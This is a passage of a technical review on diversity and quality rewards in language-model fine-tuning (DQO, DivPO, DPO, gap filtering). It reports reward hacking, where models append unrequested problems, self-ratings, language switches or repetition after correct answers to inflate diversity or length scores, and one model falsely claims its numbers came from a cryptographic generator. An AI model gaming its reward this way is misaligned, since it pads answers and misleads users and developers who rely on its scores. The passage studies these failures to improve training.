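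They first tried DQO on a toy task in which the model recommends a city and gives a reason. They trained one model with GRPO on the quality reward alone, one with DQO, and one with a version of DQO that replaced the determinant with average pairwise distance. They then sampled 100 recommendations from each.

| Training | Recommendations out of 100 | Chance that two recommendations match |
|---|---|---|
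| GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 94% |
| Pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 38% |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, and seven cities once each | 29% |

Pairwise distance produced two dominant cities, as the clustering argument predicts. The determinant produced eleven cities, but three of them account for 86 of the 100 recommendations. The chance of a match, calculated from the counts and shown in the last column, fell only from 38 to 29 per cent. The determinant therefore improved on pairwise distance, but by less than the number of cities suggests, and only in a single toy task.

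A diversity term can also fail by having little or no effect. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies bonuses that depend on the distance between a response and the others in its group. With two responses per prompt, the distance is the same for both, so the bonus cancels under GRPO and doesn't affect training. With K responses, GRPO gives such a bonus only (K − 2) / (2(K − 1)) of its proper weight. This fraction is a third for K = 4, three sevenths for K = 8, and less than half for any K.

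They confirmed this on a 9-billion-parameter model that they trained to match the spread of human answers to survey questions. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model collapse onto the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected version that credits each response with its effect on the whole group cut the error to 0.08. So when a developer reports that a diversity bonus did no harm, a useful first check is whether the bonus affected the policy at all.

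### A correct answer followed by filler

Chen and colleagues observed exploits of DQO in a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They first used an outcome reward, which checks only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem, which secured that reward, and then to add random or irrelevant content, which increased diversity. In their example, the problem is to find how many coins Gretchen has. The model works out and states the correct total of 110, then writes a new multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five and begins to solve it.

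The checker gives the same score with or without this filler, so the filler adds diversity without lowering measured quality, and adding it raises the combined reward at any positive α. Only the KL penalty discourages it, and that penalty may be small, because a second exercise after the first may not be very unlikely for a model trained on many lists of exercises.

Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and response embeddings, so that off-topic text would receive little reward. The model still exploited the term. One prompt asks how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to over five days. The response correctly answers 5 hours, then invents and solves an unrequested problem about Bobby's dog, which needs a two-minute walk for every meal it eats. The dog problem shares a name, a unit of time and a style with the prompt, so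 it barely lowers the similarity score.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found nearly the same exploit with a lexical measure. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a reward equal to correctness times the share of a response's 4-grams that appeared in no other response to the same problem. The model often switched to another language or added reflections on the problem's difficulty. In their example, the response gives its final answer, then adds sections on the tough parts, lessons learned and a self-rating. These sections don't help solve the problem, but other responses are unlikely to contain the same sentences.

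The reward in this experiment multiplied the quality score by diversity, so a wrong answer received no reward however varied it was. This keeps the policy from hacking the reward by giving up correctness for variety, but the policy can still add filler after a correct answer, because that response keeps its full quality score.

### What scoring the whole response changes

Chen and colleagues report that the exploit did not occur when they replaced the answer checker with a reward model. They explain that a reward model scores the entire response, so the unrelated problem about powers of five lowers the quality score. Whether the policy still adds such filler depends on α. With the reward model, DQO's responses to GSM8K were more varied than GRPO's (a distinct-4 of 0.42 against 0.32) at nearly the same accuracy (76.3 against 76.8 per cent).

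This is the most encouraging result for preference-based fine-tuning, where a reward model usually supplies the quality score anyway, but the evidence for it is limited. Chen and colleagues show examples of the exploit and state that it disappeared, without reporting the share of responses with filler under either reward. Accuracy doesn't reveal that share, because a response with filler still counts as correct. They also limited GSM8K responses to 256 tokens, which leaves less room for filler than most deployed models have.

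On the other tasks, Chen and colleagues used the same 1-billion-parameter reward model for training and for the quality scores they report. Text that the model scored too highly during training would therefore raise the reported quality too. They also asked people which set of responses was more diverse, DQO's or the baseline's, on 18 prompts. The average preference was for DQO on 17 of them, but a set full of filler might win that comparison too. They use this study to justify GPT-4o-mini as a judge of diversity, calling its scores highly correlated with the human ones, but the 18 pairs of scores they print have a correlation of only about 0.4.

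Whole-response scoring also works only if the scorer penalizes filler. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes story-writing models that were trained directly on their own verification of their stories. These models inserted stray non-English tokens mid-sentence, and one model's repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6. The reward contained no diversity term, but the case shows that obvious junk can persist even when the full text is scored.

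Subtler filler is harder to classify. Li and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with their main method, DARLING, which multiplies a reward model's score by the share of other responses that a classifier labels as different in meaning. In one of their examples, a user asks for the name of one shop to buy a leather wallet from and says they don't need the reasoning. The original model answers "Amazon" in all four responses. The trained model names three shops across four responses, which is useful variety, but it justifies each choice at length, against the user's request. It names one shop twice, and Li and colleagues count those two responses as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ.

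When asked to pick a number, the original model chose 53 every time, while the trained model chose it in two of four responses. Three of the trained model's responses also claim, implausibly, that the number came from a cryptographically strong random-number generator. These examples cannot show whether the diversity term caused the extra text, because reward models often favour longer answers even without such a term. Still, they are what one would expect if the policy had found filler that scores acceptably on both the reward model and the diversity term.

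In the same study, the 4-gram reward worked better with a reward model than with an answer checker. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on it did about as well as one trained with DARLING when GPT-4o judged quality. But it produced only 3.6 distinct meanings on a benchmark of open-ended prompts, compared with 5.5 for DARLING, 5.3 for the original model and 2.1 for GRPO. Much of the added variety in wording therefore did not add variety in meaning. Methods that use diversity to select preference pairs, such as DivPO, also require choosing how to measure diversity.

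### When diversity outweighs the quality score

A reward model discourages filler only if the diversity term can't add more reward than quality can. Chen and colleagues in effect tested this on Dolly, a set of general instructions, with a 1-billion-parameter model. They varied the weight γ on the identity matrix, replacing L + I with L + γI. The third column below, which follows from the credit formula, is α times the difference in credit between a response unrelated to three identical ones and a response that repeats them.

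| α | γ | Most to gain from being different | Distinct-4 | Quality of one response | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 6.41 | 8.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.84 | 6.04 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.12 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 6.38 |

Quality holds up while the potential gain from diversity is below about 1, which is also roughly the quality reward of the best responses. When the gain is twice that, distinct-4 reaches 0.96 and quality falls by almost half. A policy can then earn a higher total reward with a worthless response, provided that it resembles no other. Chen and colleagues similarly explain that the identity matrix acts as a regulariser and that a low γ gives diversity priority. The table also shows that α and γ can be judged by their combined effect on the gain, since three quite different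 settings with a gain near 1 produced nearly the same distinct-4.

The quality scores in these rows are comparable with each other but not with scores elsewhere in the paper. For the setting in the first row, the paper reports 5.92 in its main results and 6.56 here, without explaining the difference. It also includes no responses from the last run, which may have produced gibberish or coherent text on the wrong subject.

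Diversity has over four times as much influence in the last row as in the first, although α is 1 in both. A constant added for numerical stability controlled how much quality the policy could sacrifice.

### Does pass@n separate useful variety from empty variety?

Chen and colleagues argue that DQO's variety is useful because it improves *pass@n*, the highest score among n responses to a prompt. When answers are either right or wrong, the average pass@n is the share of problems with at least one correct response. The argument is plausible because a model that tries several different approaches may find a correct answer when its usual approach fails, whereas rewording a wrong answer or adding a paragraph to it doesn't make it correct.

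On GSM8K, pass@10 did reveal variety in wording that didn't help solve more problems. GRPO-likelihood, a rival method that gives extra reward to unlikely responses, had a distinct-4 of 0.86, compared with 0.32 for plain GRPO, but its pass@10 was lower, at 80.4 per cent compared with 87.9. DQO had a much lower distinct-4 than GRPO-likelihood and a pass@10 of 91.2 per cent.

A rise in pass@n is weaker evidence than a failure to rise, partly because guessing can raise it. On a four-option question, a policy that picks at random is right 25 per cent of the time, but ten tries include the correct option 94 per cent of the time. A policy that repeats the same answer to a question on every try, and is right on 60 per cent of questions, scores 60 per cent on both pass@1 and pass@10, so the random policy looks far better by pass@10.

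Blind guessing would help less on GSM8K because its answers are numbers, but the γ experiments showed the same pattern. With α = 1, lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 raised pass@10 from 91.2 to 93.9 per cent but reduced single-response accuracy from 76.3 to 73.3 per cent. The new model is therefore better for someone who can check ten answers but worse for someone who reads only one. With α = 2, the same change reduced both measures, with single-response accuracy falling from 76.7 to 63.5 per cent and pass@10 from 92.7 to 91.3 per cent.

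Pass@n can also rise during a run that contains plain reward hacking. In Li and colleagues' competition-mathematics experiment, the 4-gram reward raised average pass@128 from 53.4 per cent under GRPO to 54.5, while pass@1 fell from 23.4 to 22.5. The policy trained with this reward wrote reflections on its own performance after its answers. These didn't affect pass@128 because the checker ignores filler in both training and evaluation. DARLING reached a much higher pass@128 of 61.0 and pass@1 of 26.9, so the small rise under the 4-gram reward at least hinted that something was missing.

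When a reward model supplies the scores, as on Dolly, taking the best of ten also selects for responses that the reward model overrates. If scores are roughly normal, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Raising the standard deviation of a policy's scores from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore adds 0.77 to its pass@10 without changing its average, whether the extra spread comes from quality or from the reward model's errors. DQO's advantage over PPO on Dolly was smaller than this, at 0.35 (8.74 against 8.39).

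Pass@n can also undervalue variety. A reader who wants five different plots for a story benefits from variety even if all five are equally good, but that variety doesn't raise pass@n. The measure suits tasks in which someone will pick the best response and can recognise it. In other tasks, a developer can conclude at most that variety which lowers pass@n, like that of GRPO-likelihood, is probably not helping. To detect filler, the developer has to look at what comes after the answer.

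### Length rewards and repetition

Other auxiliary terms lead models to add different kinds of filler. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward that depended on correctness and length. Correct solutions received a higher reward if they were short, and wrong ones received a smaller penalty if they were long. The smaller penalty was meant to make the model think longer about problems it was failing to solve. With enough training, the model instead lengthened its solutions to hard problems by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues had taken as a sign that it was trying another approach.

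They added a penalty for repeated n-grams, which worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole solution. Solutions became shorter and benchmark scores improved. The exploit was strongest when training accuracy was low, presumably because the length of wrong solutions then accounted for more of the reward. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports similar repetition in a medical reasoning model trained with a length reward, and a similar penalty added in response.

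Training doesn't always lead to lasting repetition. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports a run that rewarded format and length, where repetition started high, dropped after about 15 training steps and stayed low. Repetition was measured by the longest repeated passage, so padding that didn't repeat would not have been detected.

A repetition penalty is also a diversity term, because the share of repeated n-grams in a response is 1 minus its distinct-n. *Gazal-R1* states that its penalty ensures that extra length adds novel and meaningful content, but the penalty can only ensure that the content is novel. A policy can still satisfy both the length term and the repetition penalty by solving one problem and then starting on another.

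## How does a composite score mislead training on preference pairs?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not query a reward during training. If developers build the preference pairs with a composite score, the score affects the policy only by determining beforehand which response counts as chosen, so any flaw in the score reaches the policy through those labels.

### A small difference in score becomes a full label

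In the earlier four-response example with α = 0.5, the composite reward is 0.90 for response A and 0.95 for the more diverse response B. A developer who labels pairs by composite reward marks B as chosen and A as rejected, although B's quality is 0.15 lower.

The finished pair doesn't record how close the two rewards were. In reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, the optimal policy would respond to the reward gap of 0.05 by raising the odds of B against A by a factor of e^(0.05/0.1), or 1.65. DPO has no such stopping point on a pair that B always wins, because every further rise in the odds lowers the loss. Even after a 58-fold rise, the pair's weight in the gradient is still four-fifths of its initial value.

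Always choosing the higher-scoring response discards the size of the score gap. The developer could instead draw each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model. B would then win about 51 per cent of the draws, and with many draws, DPO's target would be the same factor of 1.65.

It also means that α only determines which response is labelled as preferred. For this pair, the policy learns to prefer A when α is below 0.375 and B when it is above, so the training pair is the same at α = 0.4 as at α = 4. In reinforcement learning, the push towards B would keep growing with α.

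Different pairs flip at different values of α, so the effect is more gradual across a whole dataset. Suppose that quality and diversity are independent and roughly normal, with the spreads used earlier (0.05 and 0.20), and that α = 0.5. If the developer pairs responses at random, the chosen response is the more diverse one in 85 per cent of pairs but the higher-quality one in only 65 per cent. About a third of the labels favour the lower-quality response, and nearly all these errors favour diversity, so they don't partly cancel out as random errors would.

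Sampling the responses once, before training, offers some protection because the labels can then reward only exploits that appear in those responses. Online DPO weakens this protection because it samples new responses from the current policy and labels them during training. If one round makes an exploit slightly more common, that exploit can win more pairs in the next.

### What one update does to the pair

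A gradient step on this pair moves the policy's parameters in the direction

β · σ(−m) · (∇ log π(B) − ∇ log π(A))

where m is the implicit reward of B minus that of A. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so m = 0 and the factor in front is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Neither q, d nor α appears anywhere in the expression.

Suppose both responses explain how to remove a wine stain and open with the same sentence. The gradients for that sentence cancel exactly. From the first word that differs, the update favours each of B's words, given the text before it, and works against A's. If B contains an unusual but sound tip, a mistaken claim about bleach and an anecdote about a dinner party, the update favours all three. The designers wanted to reward only the tip, but a single label for the whole response can't separate it from the rest. What the policy learns in general depends on the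 other pairs. The updates accumulate for features that appear repeatedly in chosen responses, and the calculation above suggests that these would mostly be features that raise the diversity score.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives that, if responses do not influence one another, a training step raises a response's probability when its win rate in the data exceeds the win rate that the current policy implies. In our pair, B's win rate is 1 and the implied rate is 0.5, so B's probability rises and A's falls.

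They then trained for one step on a single real pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while the likelihood of unrelated responses barely changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. A bad label can therefore affect text that nobody has scored.

After a step on a whole dataset of pairs, however, the probability of many chosen responses fell, an effect known as *likelihood displacement*. Kim and colleagues attribute it partly to similarities between responses, which let the update for one pair interfere with another. The DPO loss can still fall in such cases because it depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. So a developer who sees B's probability fall can't conclude that the label did no harm.

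### DivPO replaces the sum with a threshold

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, a method that builds preference pairs without adding quality and diversity together. DivPO samples a pool of responses to a prompt and scores each with a reward model. The chosen set holds the responses whose scores are in the top ρ per cent of the score range, and the rejected set holds those in the bottom ρ per cent. DivPO pairs the most diverse response in the chosen set with the least diverse one in the rejected set, and trains on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss. At ρ = 0, it pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, as DPO pipelines commonly do. At ρ = 50, every response belongs to one of the sets.

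In the earlier four-response example, with ρ = 30 per cent, the chosen set is A and D and the rejected set is B and C. DivPO labels A chosen because it is more diverse than D, and B rejected because it is less diverse than C. The weighted sum gives the opposite label.

DivPO's threshold keeps a response with low reward out of the chosen set, however diverse the response is. The rule also guarantees that the two responses in a pair differ in reward by at least (1 − 2ρ) of the reward range, or 40 per cent of it at ρ = 30 per cent.

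Within the chosen set, however, diversity alone determines the choice, and quality can drop by up to ρ of the range. This maximum drop depends on the worst response in the pool. If nine responses score between 0.7 and 0.8 and the tenth scores 0, then ρ = 30 per cent admits anything above 0.56, so the threshold no longer excludes any of the nine.

DivPO can also leave unusual bad responses out of the training pairs. At ρ = 30 per cent, it rejects the least diverse of the poor responses, so C, the worst and most diverse of the four, appears in no pair. The policy therefore gets no direct signal against C. At ρ = 0, C would be the rejected response.

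Lanchantin and colleagues' first experiment partly supports this. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation, in a fixed data format. They treated all valid outputs as equally good, so only diversity determined which outputs were chosen and which were rejected. To limit the loss of quality during training, they added pairs with a random valid output as the chosen one and a random invalid output as the rejected one.

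The original model named more than 10 per cent of its people Astrid. On average across the three attributes, the number of different values was 8.5 per cent of the number of valid outputs after online DPO and 54.1 per cent after online DivPO. The paper's headline gain of 45.6 per cent is the difference in percentage points, and the ratio is more than six to one. Nearly all of DivPO's outputs were valid, compared with 45.5 per cent of the original model's. A reward model not used to build these pairs scored DivPO's outputs at 0.141 and online DPO's at 0.139.

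In the second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored the lists. When ρ was 30 per cent and responses that the policy found less probable counted as more diverse, DivPO's lists were 74.6 per cent more diverse than DPO's and 6.4 per cent lower in quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from DPO used 31 different words and 16 from DivPO used 58, with the same average score. DivPO's words included "omniscient" and "panoramic", which fit the title, but also "ennui" and "amulet", which are only loosely connected to it.

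Lanchantin and colleagues then gave each model's lists to the original Llama as seeds for one-paragraph stories.

| Source of the keywords | Different words | ArmoRM score of the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

Quality falls as ρ rises, slowly at first and faster towards 50 per cent. DivPO therefore still trades quality for diversity, but the designers set how much quality a chosen response may lose rather than how much quality to give up for each unit of diversity.

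On the story tasks, ArmoRM both selected the training pairs and supplied the quality scores, a weakness that the evaluation of DQO shared. Lanchantin and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM did not mark down lists with the wrong number of words, so such lists could have entered the chosen set. In evaluation they gave those lists a score of zero, and DivPO still scored 39.6 per cent above the original model, so it evidently didn't learn to ignore the required length altogether. Their main comparisons, with supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO, show that DivPO adds variety with a modest loss in measured quality, but not how much better it is than using labels from a well-chosen weighted sum.

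### Small weights in a policy that designs experiments

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, did label DPO pairs with a weighted sum, and in a setting where they could measure true performance. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, proposes experiments on a simulated network of variables, such as fixing one variable at 1.3 and observing the rest. A second model, the learner, uses the results to estimate how the variables affect one another. At each step the policy proposes four experiments, and the system tries each of them on a copy of the learner and scores it with

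R = ΔL + 0.1w + 0.05D

ΔL is the reduction in the learner's prediction error. w is higher for variables that the learner still predicts badly, and D is higher for variables and values that the policy has seldom tried. The highest-scoring experiment becomes the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response.

According to Cooper and Velasquez, the small weights keep ΔL at about 80–90 per cent of the reward. On a network of five variables, the learner's final error averaged 0.92, compared with 2.17 when experiments were chosen at random. Without the diversity term, the policy kept experimenting on a single variable and the error rose to 2.82, worse than random. Here, a small auxiliary term in the labels prevented this collapse and improved true performance.

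It is less clear that the small weights caused the good result. The term's weight is 0.1, but the definition of w contains a factor of 60, so the term multiplies a variable's share of the total error by up to 6. A variable with half the total error and no recent experiments would add 3 to the reward, nearly as much as the error on the hardest variable, which was 3.3 before it fell to 0.05.

The balance between the reward terms probably also changes during a run. Cooper and Velasquez report that ΔL falls about 500-fold as the learner improves. If ΔL supplied 85 per cent of the reward at the start and the other terms stayed the same size, it would supply about 1 per cent by the end. They prove that such a fall doesn't change the ranking of experiments, but the proof assumes that the whole reward shrinks by a common factor. The w term depends on shares of the error, so it might not shrink with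 ΔL. In their data, the rank correlation from one episode to the next was above 0.85, but the ranking could still drift slowly over many episodes.

The preference labels, like GRPO's updates, depend on how much each reward term varies between the candidates, so a term's share of the total reward is the wrong quantity to check.

One of the five runs on this network also failed to learn one relationship. Its error on the relevant variable was 1.73, compared with at most 0.22 in the other runs. Cooper and Velasquez suggest that the learner may have started from unlucky initial weights, or that the diversity term may have drawn the policy away from that variable too early. The second would be a mild case of the auxiliary term making the labels misleading.

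This evidence is encouraging for preference-based fine-tuning, but it comes from a favourable setting. A proposal that names one variable and one value has no room for padding, and the main term measures real progress. When a reward model scores an essay, the essay can be padded and the score doesn't measure real progress.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) traces how DPO overoptimises. The team trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using human preference pairs and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The policy's win rate rose and then fell as it moved away from the reference model. Where β allowed a large KL divergence, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter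 of a pass through the data.

They also tested SLiC and IPO, which train on the same pairs as DPO but use different losses. SLiC behaved much like DPO. IPO, which aims for a fixed difference between the implicit rewards instead of an ever larger one, overoptimised less, and hardly at all at 6.9 billion parameters. This fits the argument that the labels don't indicate when to stop widening that difference. The models are old and small, and larger ones held up better within the range tested, so the problem may not be as severe in current models, even if the pattern holds.

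Length was one feature that the policies overused. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted its implicit reward, and found that it did so best in the smallest models and under the tightest KL limits. A length penalty changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. The policies must therefore have been exploiting something besides length.

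The loss constrains the policy only weakly because it compares only responses in the dataset, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two pairs, one in which the first response beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. The loss is at its minimum whenever the policy makes these two responses equally likely, assuming they were equally likely under the reference model. The policy could give each a probability of one half, or it could almost always produce the third response, which appears in neither pair, as long as the first two remain equally likely. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, DPO, SLiC and IPO all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

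With composite rewards, scoring whole responses seemed to discourage filler in reinforcement learning. It works by scoring what the policy currently writes, but offline DPO scores only the responses collected at the start. If training makes a new kind of filler more likely, no label will penalize it.

### Chance errors in rarely compared responses

The labels can mislead DPO even if the designers' reward is perfect, because comparisons are noisy and most responses appear in few of them. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two resulting failures.

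*Type I reward hacking* occurs when a poor response looks good by chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose true reward is one point lower than that of a good response still wins 27 per cent of comparisons between them. If the poor response appears in the dataset only once and wins, DPO raises it above the good response, even if the good response appears in many other comparisons.

*Type II reward hacking* occurs when a good response looks bad by chance. The initial model may already produce the response often, but it appears only rarely in the dataset and happens to lose those comparisons. Training then lowers its probability, which makes the model worse.

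Rashidinejad and Tian prove that both failures can happen with only three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. In their examples, DPO with any positive β loses more than 0.15 of expected reward to Type I hacking, or more than 0.10 to Type II, in at least about one in ten datasets. They built these examples to make the methods fail, so one in ten is not an estimate of how often this happens with real datasets.

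Keeping close to the reference model doesn't solve the problem because the KL divergence doesn't depend on how often a response appears in the data. In the Type I example, the reference model gives all three responses the same probability, so the penalty is the same for moving towards the untested poor response as for moving towards the well-tested good one. In the Type II example, the reference model is already the best available policy, but DPO still moves away from it because of the losing label.

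Their remedy, POWER-DL, combines two changes. The first, which alters the objective and adds a term that raises the probability of chosen responses, prevents Type I hacking in their example but not Type II. The second adjusts the labels during training so that rarely compared pairs soon stop affecting the policy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 31.5 per cent with POWER-DL and 18.5 per cent with DPO. That was the largest gain; with another model and dataset, the win rates were 49.0 and 44.2 per cent. Training improved overall, but these scores don't measure how much of the gain came from preventing either kind of hacking.

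More comparisons would correct an error due to chance, but the composite score R ranks B above A however often the developer repeats the comparison. The harm can still resemble Type II hacking. If A was a good answer and the model's usual one, training on the composite label makes the model give it less often.

Diversity-based selection may also make Type I hacking more likely. DivPO selects chosen responses that the policy seldom produces, so few other pairs are likely to contain anything similar. Dai and colleagues found that reward models judge unusual text less accurately. If the reward model overrates a rare response enough to lift it over the threshold, there may be no other pair to correct the mistake.

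### Hacking or overfitting?

Researchers disagree about whether to call DPO's failures reward hacking. Dai and colleagues describe overoptimisation as a policy exploiting a reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses. On that description, offline DPO has no reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues call reward hacking "not well-defined" for DPO-type methods, and they treat overfitting to a fixed dataset and reward hacking as different types of overoptimisation. Rashidinejad and Tian use the term for DPO without reservation, on the grounds that training on pairs also learns an implicit reward, which can be wrong.

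Kim and colleagues looked for hacking in online DPO and reported "no sign" of it. They replaced the chosen responses in a preference dataset with the samples that a reward model scored highest, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the result with DPO, and then repeated the process with samples from the new model. The reward-model scores rose in both rounds, and the final model beat one trained on the original pairs in 58.6 per cent of comparisons. This is good evidence that reward-model labels need not cause hacking. But the experiment covered two rounds and used a single quality score. Adding a diversity term would have given the model an easier way to get its samples chosen.

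When a composite score R supplies the preference labels, measurement can help settle whether a drop in quality is reward hacking. The developer can sample new responses from the trained policy, score them with the same R, and have people or an independent judge rate their quality. If R has risen while quality has fallen, the policy has learned what R rewards and the fault is in the score. This is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, even though the policy was never trained on R directly. If both have fallen, the policy has failed to learn what the labels reward, and the cause is more likely to be overfitting or a drift towards unscored responses.

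Stopping earlier or collecting more pairs can reduce overfitting, but more pairs with the same composite labels would only teach the policy more reliably to write like B.

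## Why should filtering pairs by reward gap help, and when does it backfire?

When two responses have nearly the same score, as A and B do, a small scoring error can reverse the label, and DPO treats that label like any other. Developers often discard such pairs with a *gap filter*, which keeps a pair only if the chosen response outscores the rejected one by at least a threshold. The filter removes labels that random error could easily have reversed. It is much less effective at removing labels that are wrong because the score rewards the wrong thing, and it can raise their share of the data.

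### The procedure and the two kinds of gap

The developer samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and forms pairs, labeling the higher-scoring response in each as chosen. The filter discards every pair whose reward gap is below a set threshold, and the policy trains on the rest. Pairing only the best response with the worst is also a kind of filter, because it selects the widest gap available. If scores are roughly normal, that gap averages 2.3 standard deviations with five samples per prompt and 5.5 with 200.

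This gap comes from a reward model. Some papers filter instead on the gap between DPO's implicit rewards, which measures how far a policy has already moved towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that filters on the reward model's gap usually keep pairs with large gaps, while filters on the implicit gap tend to keep pairs with small ones. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), for example, keeps pairs with small implicit gaps. Because every implicit gap is zero at the start of DPO, it computes the gaps with a policy that has already been through preference training.

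The two rules conflict on a pair with large gaps of both kinds, which one keeps and the other discards. Huang and colleagues reconcile them by noting that the gaps are equal for the optimal policy. The reward model's gap is then a target, the implicit gap is the progress so far, and the difference is what remains to be learned. They rank pairs by

|r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)| − |r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻)|

where r is the reward model's score and r̂ the implicit reward.

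The absolute values matter when the two rewards disagree about which response is better. In one pair, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points, while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and look like ideal training data. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the formula would give the same low score to a pair on which the reward model was right and the policy badly mistaken, and the policy needs to train on such pairs. Using the formula therefore assumes that strong disagreement comes more often from the reward model's errors than from the policy's.

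### Why a wide gap should mean a reliable label

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater would prefer the rejected response with probability σ(−gap), which is 38 per cent at a gap of 0.5, 27 per cent at 1 and 5 per cent at 3. A threshold of 3 therefore keeps only pairs on which raters would disagree with the label at most 5 per cent of the time.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Less is More*, that noisy labels can shrink the fitted reward towards zero. If a random error shifts the reward gap before the label is produced, preferences look weaker than they are. When the error is large enough to swamp the gap, the labels are coin tosses, and the best fit is a reward that gives every response to a prompt the same score. Wide gaps protect against this because σ is flat there, so an error of ordinary size barely changes the label probabilities. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025)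 also derives faster convergence for DPO when the reward and the policy's probabilities both separate the two responses widely and in the same direction.

The percentages hold only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that a gap of 1 corresponds to 73 per cent agreement among raters. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for a given scale of scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves each ranking unchanged but turns a gap of 0.225 into 2.25, which lowers the predicted disagreement from 44 to 10 per cent.

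Some reward models are close to calibrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared accuracy with the logistic curve and found a very good match for models trained on helpfulness comparisons. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. But accuracy fell when both responses had high scores, which is a problem for filtering because a well-trained policy produces mostly such pairs.

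Other scores can't be read as probabilities without further work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats open-source reward models as potentially overconfident, so it groups pairs with similar predictions and replaces those predictions with the observed share of each label. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) excluded two reward models from its calibration test because they were trained with quantile regression, so their scores can't be interpreted as probabilities. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) calls a gap in rubric scores only a proxy for a calibrated reward gap.

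Even if q is perfectly calibrated, the composite score q + αd is calibrated only if raters value diversity at exactly the rate α.

### Why a wide gap also contains more error

The objection to filtering starts from how a wide gap comes about. Suppose that the observed gap is the true gap plus an independent error, and that both are normal with mean zero. Gao and colleagues give the expected true value for a single score, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) extends the same model to the difference between two scores. The expected true gap is

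observed gap × Var(true gap) / (Var(true gap) + Var(error))

If the true gap and the error have equal variances, half of any observed gap is error on average. A pair with an observed gap of 1 has an expected true gap of 0.5 and an expected error of 0.5. At an observed gap of 3, both are 1.5. Raising the threshold therefore increases the share of labels with the correct sign, but it also increases the average error in the pairs that remain.

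The table shows this for thresholds measured in standard deviations of the true gap. A label is correct if the chosen response is truly better. In the last column, the reward model also adds 10 to one response's score in 1 per cent of pairs, regardless of that response's merit.

| Threshold | Pairs kept | Correct labels | Average error in favour of the chosen response | Correct labels with rare large errors |
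|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 0.56 | 75% |
| 1 | 48% | 88% | 0.92 | 87% |
| 2 | 16% | 96% | 1.32 | 93% |
| 3 | 3% | 99% | 1.75 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 99.9% | 2.21 | 66% |

Deng and colleagues see the growing error as a benefit. Selecting pairs with wide gaps skews the errors towards the chosen response and inflates the fitted reward, which offsets the shrinkage that noisy labels cause. But the two effects cancel only if they are the same size. Deng and colleagues note that regularisation or early stopping is still essential, because once the reward ranks every pair correctly, scaling it up always lowers the loss.

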